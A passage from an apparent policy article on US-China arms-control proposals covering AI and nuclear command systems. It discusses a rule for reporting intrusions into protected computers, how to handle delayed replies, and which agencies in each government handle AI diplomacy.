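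The incident also exposes a gap in the first sentence. The same computer might also relay data about approaching aircraft, so American lawyers could argue that it was part of China's conventional air defences. The two countries could agree that the country reporting an intruder decides whether the computer is protected, and that the other stops its intrusion before disputing the decision. Exchanging lists of protected computers would not work, because each list would show the other country what to attack. China could abuse the reporting rule by claiming that every computer was protected. The United States would then lose some intelligence, but it could withdraw from the agreement if the claims became absurd.

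A reply within thirty minutes would come too late if missiles were already in flight. But Chinese officers could check their own satellites and radars while they waited, and if neither showed a launch, they would not need to act before the reply came. If the explanation after three days was unconvincing, China could protest without raising its alert level by suspending something easy to restore, such as the display of its missile trucks.

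Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals. CISS, the Tsinghua University centre that runs the expert dialogue with Brookings, favours mutually recognised red lines and a shared ranking of AI risks. Perry World House started a project in November 2026 to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. It thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than most other agreements on either subject.

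The two governments also assign responsibility for AI differently. According to AsiaOne, China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons, while the United States divides it among several agencies. Bessent has led much of the American diplomacy on AI, but the Treasury does not run nuclear command networks or submarines. Any agreement covering them would need negotiators from the Pentagon and from China's Central Military Commission.
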